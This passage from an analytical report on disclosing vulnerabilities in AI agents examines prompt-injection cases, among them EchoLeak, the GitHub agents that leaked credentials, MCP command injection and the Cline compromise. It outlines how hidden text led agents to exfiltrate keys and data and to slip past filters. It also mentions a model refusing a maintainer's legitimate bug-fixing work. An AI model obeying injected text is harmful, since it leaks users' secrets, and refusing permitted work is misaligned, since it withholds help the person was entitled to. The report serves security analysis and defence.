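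LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. That is hard to justify, because a 10 is meant for attacks that require no action by the user, and here the user has to ask for help with the calendar. The user must also have installed an extension that can run programs. LayerX says the attack works reliably but gives no success rate.

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company reasoned that users choose which extensions to install and what to allow them to do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has let the tools run without permission prompts, and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software. LayerX said that Anthropic had decided not to fix the flaw "at this time".

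LayerX presents the missing confirmation prompt as a failure of the product, while Anthropic presents it as the result of a choice the user made earlier. If Anthropic is right about the setting, LayerX should have listed it among the test conditions. But Anthropic's comparison with ordinary software is incomplete. Someone who installs a program that can run commands expects it to run their own commands, but not necessarily those of anyone who can put an event in their calendar.

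Geordie AI, which also sells security for agents, disputes part of Anthropic's defence. In its advisory, it warns that connectors built into Claude Desktop can, if switched on, expose users to the same problem even without third-party extensions. It also describes the attack as a known pattern, which undercuts LayerX's presentation of it as novel.

### Permission and access

The vendors' best argument is that the user gave permission, provided the user understood what they were allowing. An agent that asked for approval at every step would be useless, and some people want a tool that runs commands unattended, so a vendor can't treat every unattended command as a flaw.

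The argument is weaker when the user approves something they can't see. OX found that coding tools asked for approval to edit the settings file even when the user did not know what the new settings would do. Check Point Research noticed a similar problem in Claude Code, which keeps project settings in an ordinary file that anyone allowed to change the project's code can edit. A developer who opens a colleague's project may not realise that it contains instructions for the agent.

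Permission prompts also don't protect against some of OX's attacks. Anthropic's statement about approving a file change applies to the coding tools, but not to a web page where a stranger types a command into someone else's server, because the server's owner never sees a permission prompt. For those cases, Anthropic relies on its other argument, that developers must check what they pass to the protocol.

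Claims about what access an attacker needs should be checked just as carefully. Bisheng, one of the products in OX's research, required attackers to log in, but anyone could register an account. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, gave a session token to any visitor, and OX found 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet. An "authenticated" attacker can therefore be anyone from a trusted administrator to a stranger who has just signed up. OX reported the LangFlow problem on 11 January and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

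### Who should fix a shared flaw

Researchers complain that each vendor passes the problem to the next. OX first found the flaw in GPT Researcher, a research agent, and traced it to LangChain's adapters and then to Anthropic's code. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected. Each reply makes sense on its own, but together they leave the person furthest from the cause to decide what to do about the flaw, and that person may not know a decision is needed.

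Vendors defend this arrangement on grounds of flexibility, which bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes as a wish to keep the protocol universal by not limiting what developers can run. A technical limit also supports Anthropic's position. The software kit can't determine whether a trusted developer or a stranger wrote a command, because only the application has that information. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so a careful developer can use the protocol safely.

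But one careful developer is weak evidence that the default is good. Seventeen CVEs for the same kind of mistake suggest that many developers misunderstand what the kit does, and an error message that appears only after the command has run makes that more likely. OX proposed two modest changes. The first would let developers fix a list of permitted commands in advance, and the second would require them to set an option with an alarming name before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. The second would not stop a careless developer, but it would make the danger visible in the code.

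A list of permitted programs gives less protection than it seems to. Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists, and OX got around both by passing instructions through the options of a permitted program. Anthropic could fairly reply that adding a list to the protocol would give developers false confidence. That would count against one of OX's proposals, but not against warning developers more clearly.

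The maintainers' rules are more careful than the word "expected" suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a program started on the user's computer may have the same privileges as the program that started it, so the kit does not try to protect either from the other. Reports that one can merely crash or stall the other are out of scope. The same bug is in scope if an attacker can reach it over a network or use it to escape a sandbox. The maintainers also commit to checking whether a flaw in one language's version of the kit affects the others, so they can release fixes together. The many separate products built on the kit have no comparable arrangement.

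Vendors can reach different decisions about the same flaw even when none of them inherited it from another. One example, though it doesn't involve agents, is Whisper Leak, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2025. It showed that someone watching encrypted traffic between a user and a model could often infer the topic of the conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers tested 28 models and notified the providers. By the time of publication, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections, and others had not. The providers had essentially the same evidence, so their decisions must have depended partly on how much they valued the privacy at stake and how burdensome the protections would be.

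Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors of products built on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on, so that researchers know where else to report.

### The load of AI-written reports

The surge in AI-written reports that led Google and GitHub to restrict their bounties also adds to the work of triage. The extra work falls on the same engineers who need time to rerun an unreliable attack 20 times.

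The volume of invented reports explains hasty refusals but doesn't justify them, since the size of the queue doesn't affect whether a particular report is right. It also makes engineers more likely to miss intermittent flaws, because an engineer who expects most reports to be invented has good reason to stop after one failed attempt to reproduce the flaw.

Bounty platforms try to discourage careless reports through reputation scores. On HackerOne, a researcher gains 7 points for a resolved report and loses 5 for one closed as not applicable. If all their reports end in one of those two ways, they gain points overall only when the vendor resolves more than 5 in 12, or about 42%. A report closed as spam loses them 10 points, so if the unresolved reports are all closed as spam instead, the threshold rises to 10 in 17, or about 59%.

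Closing a report as informative does not penalize the sender, so a person who uses AI to send hundreds of weak reports can keep going as long as a few succeed. Closing weak reports as not applicable deters this, but it also penalizes an honest researcher whose attack happened to fail when the engineer tried it. The engineer can more easily tell these two senders apart if the report states the number of attempts and successes. An AI can invent those numbers, but logs and a marker that the engineer can check are harder to fake.

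Of the nine vendors with the most detailed AI policies, two have rules on researchers' use of AI, such as requiring them to disclose it. Knowing that a researcher used AI may help a vendor organise its queue, but it doesn't reliably show whether the report is valid. For example, CodeWall's report on McKinsey's chatbot came from an AI agent's attack, and McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability.

### Telling a sound refusal from a poor one

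A sound refusal addresses the attack that the researcher reported. When some projects told OX that their code ran in a sandbox, OX agreed that this protected other users' data but pointed out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free. The projects' reply was specific enough for both sides to see what they still disagreed about. Anthropic's statement about file changes was a less satisfactory answer to OX's whole report because it addressed only one of the attack routes.

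It also helps if the vendor documented the relevant limit before the report arrived, because users can then plan around it. Anthropic added its advice about caution after OX contacted it, so developers who had already built products could not have relied on that advice. Updating the guidance was still better than leaving it unchanged, but the update suggests that the earlier version had not made the risk clear enough.

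The person who accepts a risk should be the one who would suffer from it. A developer who runs an experimental agent on a spare laptop can reasonably accept the chance of losing the laptop's contents. At the school, the secretary clicked "allow", but the phone numbers belong to the parents, who were never asked. A vendor that rejects the report because she gave permission ignores the parents' lack of consent.

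Researchers can also give vendors good reason to reject a report. A report deserves scepticism if it omits a setting the user had to change, counts every download as a potential victim, or claims the maximum severity score without showing how often the attack works. Such a report may still contain a real flaw, and a good triage engineer will assess that flaw separately from the exaggerated claims.

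Suppose the school's vendor closes the report as informative, explaining that the secretary had allowed the assistant to send mail. The researcher could reply that the secretary had allowed only the mail she asked for, and ask where the vendor warns customers that a stranger's email can make the assistant use that permission. Closing the report is defensible if the vendor can point to a clear warning and a setting that requires approval for new addresses, though a safer default would be better. If it has neither, it has accepted a risk on behalf of people who don't know about it.

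## Fixes, warnings to users and publication

If the school's vendor accepts the report, it has to choose a fix, decide what to tell its customers and agree with the researcher on what to publish. Most of the possible fixes block one step between the hostile text and the theft of phone numbers, and attackers can get around each of them.

### What each fix breaks

| Fix | Link it breaks | What it leaves open |
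|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming content | Hostile text reaches the agent | Hostile text that looks like ordinary mail |
| Retrain the model | The model follows the text | Attacks unlike those in the training |
| Remove a permission | A tool carries out the action | Other permissions that allow the same harm |
| Ask the user to confirm | A tool carries out the action | Careless approvals, and actions that need no approval |
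| Block the routes by which data leaves | The owner loses the data | Any route the vendor still allows |
| Change the documentation | None directly | Every customer who does not read it or act on it |

A filter has to distinguish hostile text from ordinary text, but a paragraph asking for the parents' phone list may read much like a genuine email from the head teacher.

OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent in late 2025, after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. The attacker is a model that drafts an attack, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft several times. Unlike outsiders, it can see the agent's full reasoning, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained the new version of the agent on the attacks that were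 succeeding and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives. It published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

Removing a permission is more dependable because it works even when the model has been fooled. In July 2026, Willison described an attack that used Claude's web-fetching tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Claude lost a useful ability, but attackers could not restore it by rewording the attack.

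Confirmation steps fail when the vendor misjudges which actions are harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison explains that images in such an email could leak data to an attacker when the message was displayed.

In their documentation, vendors leave precautions to the user. OpenAI advises people to keep Atlas logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give narrow instructions. A hidden paragraph has more opportunity to misdirect the school's assistant when a user asks it to "deal with my inbox" than when a user asks it to list today's meetings. The advice is sensible, but a secretary who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to look for such advice.

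### The GitHub agents

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on three agents used on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. He had first found that it worked on Anthropic's agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test it on Google's and GitHub's. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

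The agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events such as a proposed code change or a new issue (a bug report or request). They need credentials for their work, such as the key used to access and pay for the model and a token that allows changes to the project. They also read text that strangers write.

| Agent | What it read | What it exposed | Bounty | What the vendor changed |
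|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed change | A model key and a GitHub token, in a public comment | $100 | Blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and the comments on it | Its own model key, in a public comment | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Text in an issue that the page did not display | Four credentials, in a file it added to a proposed change | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

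The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents needed no action from the project's owner, because GitHub Actions started the agents automatically. For Copilot, somebody on the project had to assign the issue to the agent, but they would have seen only an innocent request. The Copilot attack also got past three protections that GitHub had added, which hid credentials from the agent's commands, scanned its code for secrets and restricted its network connections.

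Guan notes that a default setting in GitHub Actions limited how many projects were exposed to the attack on Claude. It withholds credentials from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Some projects override this default, which put them at risk. The default protects less against the other two attacks, which used GitHub issues.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Guan disclosed the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. The company asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and he confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit would be reasonable for a tool that reads only colleagues'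 code, provided its users know about it.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as informative, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant security risk, and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan persuaded GitHub to reopen the report with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had built the agent to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub paid him in March 2026 and said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions", but still called the problem an "architectural limitation" that it had already identified.

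The fixes were narrow. Guan argues that blocking one command achieves little when another can retrieve the same credentials, and that Anthropic should instead have allowed only the tools a reviewer needs. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said that the attack on Claude still worked in principle but that he had not tried to bypass the fix fully. He added that Google's new instructions left Gemini with the same tools as before.

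None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. This hurt users of older versions most. Projects often stay on one version of an automated tool so that an update cannot change their code unexpectedly, and those that did would keep the vulnerable version until they had a reason to upgrade. Their scanners had no identifier to look for. The vendors also did not prompt users to replace credentials that might already have leaked, or to check old issues for hidden text, which Guan recommends for Copilot.

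Anthropic fixed the review tool in public code, so an attacker watching the project could have noticed the newly blocked command and worked out why it was blocked. Ordinary users had little reason to check the code for changes.

The replies Guan published discuss the flaw but don't explain why there was no advisory. The Next Web suggests that vendors lack an established way to disclose prompt injection, which it describes as a behaviour of the model more than a bug in code. This is a weak excuse, because Microsoft had issued a CVE for a prompt injection attack on another product four months before Guan wrote to Anthropic.

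A CVE might not have protected users, though, because it normally identifies a safe version, and a version that blocks only one command may still be unsafe. An advisory to limit the agent's tools, keep it away from strangers' text and replace its keys would have been more useful to projects than a version number.

In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented new flaws that let an attacker exploit coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through a single GitHub issue. This time Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. This shows that Anthropic can use the CVE system for flaws of this kind, though one case doesn't establish a new policy.

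### EchoLeak

The earlier CVE was for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found it.

The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email. Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Aim calls this "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to ask Copilot a question.

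The attack got past several protections. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed the email because Aim had written it as if to a person and never mentioned an AI. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but Aim found that one of these was a Microsoft service that passed the request on. Copilot could also leave the email out of its list of sources.

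Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the CVE had a severity score of 9.3 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Aim also knew of no affected customers, but Microsoft is far better placed to know because it runs the service.

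Microsoft's CVE followed from a policy it announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), under which it assigns CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers don't need to act. Previously, cloud companies generally kept quiet about such flaws after fixing them on their own servers. GCVE tags EchoLeak as a flaw in a service only the vendor runs, which lets customers filter these entries out. Microsoft still follows the policy. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June 2026, states in one sentence that an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. This records that a flaw existed but gives customers little help in working out what an attacker could have read.

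The 2024 policy quotes a rule that organisations assigning CVEs should disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. The word "should" makes this strong advice rather than an obligation. The flaw in Anthropic's review tool seems to meet both conditions, since the company itself scored it 9.4 and users on older versions needed to update. Those users got no public record, whereas Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, whose potential victims had nothing to install. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, published nothing comparable for Copilot Agent.

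Microsoft's patch blocked this attack, but Ravia warns that other assistants that combine outsiders' text with private data may have the same design flaw. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, recommends separating trusted from untrusted material in the prompt, improving filters and setting tighter limits on what the assistant's output can do. Limits on output would have helped here even after the model followed the attacker's instructions, because the data could leave only if the browser loaded the image.

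### Whether to report every prompt privately

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, thinks coordinated disclosure is often the wrong procedure for prompt injection. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that vendors can't fix the underlying problem. If they block one prompt, another will turn up, often on the same day, so the block does little to protect anybody. He says calling the flaw "fixed" gives users false comfort about an agent that an attacker can still take over.

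He thinks the danger results from vendors' choices about how powerful an agent should be. Users have to live with those choices, so they need to see vivid examples of what can go wrong. He compares a successful prompt to malware. When researchers find a new malicious program for Windows, they share a fingerprint of the file as soon as they can instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a patch, and nobody claims that blocking one file solves the malware problem.

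The comparison is imperfect because publishing a prompt that a researcher has just written may give attackers a working tool they didn't have. Researchers usually find malware because criminals are already using it, so sharing its fingerprint helps defenders without giving the criminals anything new. A fingerprint also can't infect a computer, whereas the text of a prompt is the attack itself.

OpenAI agrees with Bargury's premise but not his conclusion. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but it expects that finding attacks early and patching quickly will keep lowering the risk and make attacks require more effort. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards made an adaptive attacker much less successful, which gives this view some support. Bargury is probably right that blocking one prompt achieves little,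 but retraining a model against a whole class of attacks can do more, even if some still succeed.

Microsoft made the general case for delay in May 2026, after a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published several unpatched flaws in Windows components, including its antivirus program and disk encryption. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft complained that nobody had shared the details with the company first. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft said the disclosures had put customers at "unnecessary risk", while the researcher blamed a breakdown in Microsoft's handling of reports. The usual embargo is 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, and researchers typically get credit and payment.

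The case for delaying publication is strongest for Windows, where Microsoft can patch the faulty code. For agents, it holds only to the extent that the vendor can use the time to make a change that also stops reworded versions of the attack. Bargury accepts private reporting in such cases, because a vendor can make a risky design choice without realising it. He wants those reports to address the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

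By that standard, both EchoLeak and the GitHub attacks were suitable for private reporting. Microsoft could close the route data took out of Copilot, and Anthropic could have restricted the review tool to a short list of harmless commands. If the vendor of the school's assistant has declined to require approval for new addresses, and a researcher then finds a fortieth wording that gets the assistant to send the phone list, the researcher gains little by keeping the general problem secret. They can warn the public about the assistant's permissions without publishing the wording.

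Delaying publication also has a downside when the vendor uses the time poorly. About six months passed between Guan's report to Anthropic and his public account. The company had already made its fix for most of that time, so the last few months of delay did not help users on older versions.

### How quickly a clue becomes an attack

An embargo depends on outsiders being unable to find the flaw easily while a few people prepare the fix. AI has made that a less safe assumption, especially for open-source software, where developers often discuss and test fixes in public.

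A recent example is cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A flaw in it could let a stranger's web request read files outside the folder the server was meant to share. OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) records that the project's security team received a report on 11 August. The proposed fix became public on 14 August, so anyone could read it for six days before users could install the corrected version, released on 20 August.

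Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the fix, had made it public so that more people could check it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He infers that automated systems watch public code for security fixes. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because scanners have long tried similar requests on web servers at random. He reports no successful theft of files.

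In his other experiment, before studying the fix in detail, he gave an AI agent the affected code and a general description of the kind of flaw to look for. Claude Fable, the model that had found the original flaw, refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems, and his agent wrote a working exploit for a server on his own machine in under a minute. Claude Fable's refusal delayed a maintainer who was trying to fix the software, while an attacker could have used DeepSeek instead.

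A 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, helps explain why hints matter so much. They gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 (87%) when given the public CVE descriptions, but only one without them. The sample is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the exact rates are out of date, but the gap shows how much the agent relied on being told where to look.

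Attackers have moved quickly on AI software too. Someone tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, nine hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a proof of concept. An attempt on Langflow took 20 hours. Neither interval shows that the attackers used AI, but both are much shorter than the week or two that Madhavapeddy considers reasonable for releasing a fix.

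He also cites Google's figure for the mean time to exploit, which was about 63 days in 2018–19 and is now minus seven. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers used a flaw before its patch existed. But a few long-running secret attacks can pull the mean down. If attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days, even though prompt updates would have protected people from nine of the ten. The fall since 2018 is still large, but it reflects both faster copying of public clues and more use of undisclosed flaws.

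Defenders have not kept pace. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and about three quarters contained something worth examining (quoted in Willison, 2026). GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so he publishes fixes without one. Attackers can read the fix during those weeks, before scanners that rely on CVEs can warn anyone about the old version.

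Long embargoes also risk the leaks that CERT/CC warns about. The security company Wiz reported serious flaws in the programming language PHP on 24 August 2026. According to the timeline that Willison reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports four weeks later and planned to release the patches and the details together on 21 October. He also quotes an account in which a video helped people develop exploits faster, and the exploits circulated more widely on the day the patches came out. Users then had very little time to install the patches.

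These cases involve ordinary software, and how they apply to agents depends on where the agent runs. An embargo still made sense for EchoLeak because Microsoft could fix it on its own servers before giving the public any clue. An embargo makes less sense for an agent whose code is public. Its developers need to have the release and the warning ready before they reveal the fix, or at least publish all three within hours of each other.

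### What to publish

The researcher with the school's assistant has to decide when to publish, how much detail to give and whether to name the product. Once the vendor has fixed its own servers, the researcher can repeat the test and publish. If schools have to update the assistant themselves, they need a warning as soon as the update is available. If the vendor has refused to act, waiting longer protects users only when somebody else is working on a defence.

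Published details help readers check the result and other vendors look for the same mistake, but they also help attackers. Aim published its attack in full after Microsoft's patch, and Guan published a working example of the attack on Claude. Guan's publication carried more risk because projects on older versions remained exposed and he believed the fix was incomplete. Withholding the exact text makes careless copying harder, but the cohttp case suggests it would not delay a capable attacker for long. A public report can leave out the catalogue's wording and still state what the assistant read, which permission it used, what left the school and how often the attack worked. The vendor needs the full text, and an independent tester may need it too.

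Users can rarely act on a warning that doesn't name the product. A school warned only that "some email assistants may leak data" has no reason to change a setting, but it could act the same day if the warning included the product's name, the affected versions and the setting to change. The case for leaving out the name is strongest when a fix is only days away. When several products share a flaw, naming only those the researcher tested can mislead people into thinking the others are safe. Guan named three agents but added that the pattern probably applied to any agent that reads strangers' text and has access to tools and secrets, including ones that handle email or workplace chat, though he had not tested those.

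A good warning also tells users what the fix does not cover. In *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, the developers ask everyone to upgrade quickly, but add that programmers who control access by web path must also call a new function in their own code.

### Who gains from publicity and silence

Security companies gain customers from alarming demonstrations. Ravia's account of EchoLeak calls it the first attack of its kind and ends by recommending Aim's own protective software. A memorable name such as EchoLeak also makes a flaw easier for the press to report. Bargury's company sells security for agents, so the view that vendors can't fix prompt injection suits its business. For an independent researcher like Guan, public credit may be worth far more than a $100 bounty, which gives him a reason to publish and make the finding sound important.

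Vendors benefit from staying silent about vulnerabilities, because an advisory can worry customers, attract journalists and create work for support staff. A small bounty costs almost nothing by comparison. A vendor can also benefit from publicity it controls. OpenAI published its own attack on Atlas together with the news that it had already updated the agent. Its claim that rapid patching lowers risk also gives people a reason to keep using a product it sells.

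These interests don't make either side wrong. Aim's finding was sound enough for Microsoft to patch the flaw and issue a CVE, and all three companies confirmed Guan's. The interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Microsoft's statement that no one exploited EchoLeak, or for words like "first" and "critical" in a press release. A vendor could make its assurance easier to trust by saying which logs it searched and how far back they went. A researcher could do the same by publishing the conditions that limit the attack, as Guan did when he explained GitHub's default protection for credentials.

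## What real attackers have done

Evidence of real attacks on AI agents is patchy. Much of it shows only that somebody planted hostile text, not that an agent read it, obeyed it or caused a loss. If a school receives a catalogue containing hidden instructions for its AI assistant, it knows somebody tried to attack it, but it needs to check the assistant's log and the outgoing mail to find out whether the attack succeeded.

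Researchers have found plenty of text planted on public websites to manipulate AI agents, but they have documented far fewer cases in which an agent followed it. Many of the confirmed attacks on software for building agents did not involve manipulating a model.

### Hostile text on public websites

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static websites such as blogs and forums.

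Google first used a program to pick out pages containing phrases common in prompt injections. This search alone would have produced mostly false alarms, because security researchers quote the same phrases in papers and teaching material. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website authors asked assistants to add useful context when summarising their pages, which Google considers benign. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, in one case with text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other website owners tried to keep AI agents away. One sent them to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste an agent's time and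 its owner's money.

Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. The example it published was a website author's experiment. Several pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these simple instructions were unlikely to work. It also found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This suggests that attackers had not copied those demonstrations onto ordinary websites on any significant scale, which is relevant to the argument over publishing attacks.

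Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret because Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also did not say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a difference in size could explain some or all of the growth. Google concluded that interest in these attacks is growing, which is plausible, but three months of data are weak evidence for it.

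The scan also had large gaps. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, which excludes most social media. Google knows of prompt injections on social media and plans to study them separately. Because Common Crawl archives public pages, it also contains no private email, calendar invitations or shared documents, which several of the most serious demonstrations used. The scan's first stage could find only text with familiar wording, so it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which also got past Microsoft's filter.

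Google's results are therefore good evidence that crude attacks on ordinary websites were mostly harmless in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the risk from an attacker who writes one careful email to one company.

### Unit 42 and Forcepoint

Two security companies published similar collections. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its monitoring of the web. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described 10 live pages that Forcepoint found.

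| | Google | Unit 42 | Sewani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | An archive of public pages | The company's own monitoring data | Live public websites |
| What they published | Categories and a trend | 12 cases, and how common each aim was | Ten pages |
| How they describe the threat | Experiments and pranks, likely to get worse | "actively weaponized" | "actively weaponized" |
| Cases of an agent obeying | None | None | None |

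Unit 42's most convincing case is a scam advertisement it reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to make an AI ad checker approve it. The scammer had an obvious financial motive and had put in some effort. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad-checking agent.

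Unit 42 rates each case by what the text tells an agent to do, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A hidden line on a small website telling an agent to delete its database is rated "critical" even if it is unlikely to work. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, second to making the agent produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. The severity ratings may overstate how many of these were serious attempts to destroy data. Google looked at the same kind of text and thought most of the people who wrote it were experimenting or joking.

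Sewani goes further, writing that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". The evidence is the text of the pages, which cannot show whether an agent read them or acted on them. Several of the ten also look like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to include the word "cows" in summaries of the page, and a third is labelled "AI funnies" in its code.

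Another page asks AI assistants for a secret key, and Sewani classifies it as attempted theft. But the page also tells them not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so its author may have wanted to stop people from using AI to solve a puzzle.

The page with the clearest potential for harm tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. It appears in both companies' collections, so adding their totals would count it twice. Sewani argues, perhaps rightly, that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show that the author meant an agent to make the payment. Neither company reports that any agent did.

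Sewani also found similar text on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. The similarity is weak evidence, because people also copy jokes from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against hostile web pages, while Google sells AI systems that read them, so each has a commercial reason to describe the threat as it does. They disagree more about what to call the pages than about what the pages do. All three studies date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so they cannot show whether attacks have since grown in scale and sophistication, as Google expected. Agents have become more capable since then, so hijacking one is more useful to an attacker.

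### The attack on Cline

An attack on Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, got much further. The attacker exploited an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude that Cline used to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, not the agent Cline distributes.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this assistant by opening an issue, and that the assistant could run commands. If the issue's title contained instructions, Claude might follow them and run a stranger's code. The assistant had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary files with the job that released a new version of Cline every night. An attacker who tampered with those files could reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

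A review of the assistant's own permissions would have missed most of this danger, because those permissions were fairly narrow and the attacker reached the credentials through a different job that trusted the same files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately. The dates below come from Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) and from Cline, except the date of the hostile issue, which comes from Enterprise Security Tech.

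| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the assistant |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets only an automatic-looking ticket number |
| 28 January | Somebody opens an issue containing hostile instructions |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest tampering |
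| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the assistant within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody uses an old credential to publish an altered version of Cline |

The hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan published, so his publication did not prompt it, although the altered version came out eight days after he published. The issue appeared 27 days after his first report, and Cline could have closed this route at any time in that period by switching off the assistant. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

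Khan's work may still have helped the attacker. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's proof of concept in public before Khan had announced it. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan stressed that he had tested on a copy of the project, not Cline's own repository. This protected Cline from the test itself, but a public copy may also show attackers how the attack works, so researchers who test this way should keep the copy private.

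The evidence that Claude obeyed the attacker is strong but indirect. In Khan's copy of the project, Claude followed the planted instructions in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. On the real project, someone posted a hostile issue, then the release jobs showed signs of tampering, and then a credential was stolen. Khan was not certain that the attacker had entered through the assistant, but he considered it the most obvious route. Cline's account describes the same route but does not include a log of what the assistant did.

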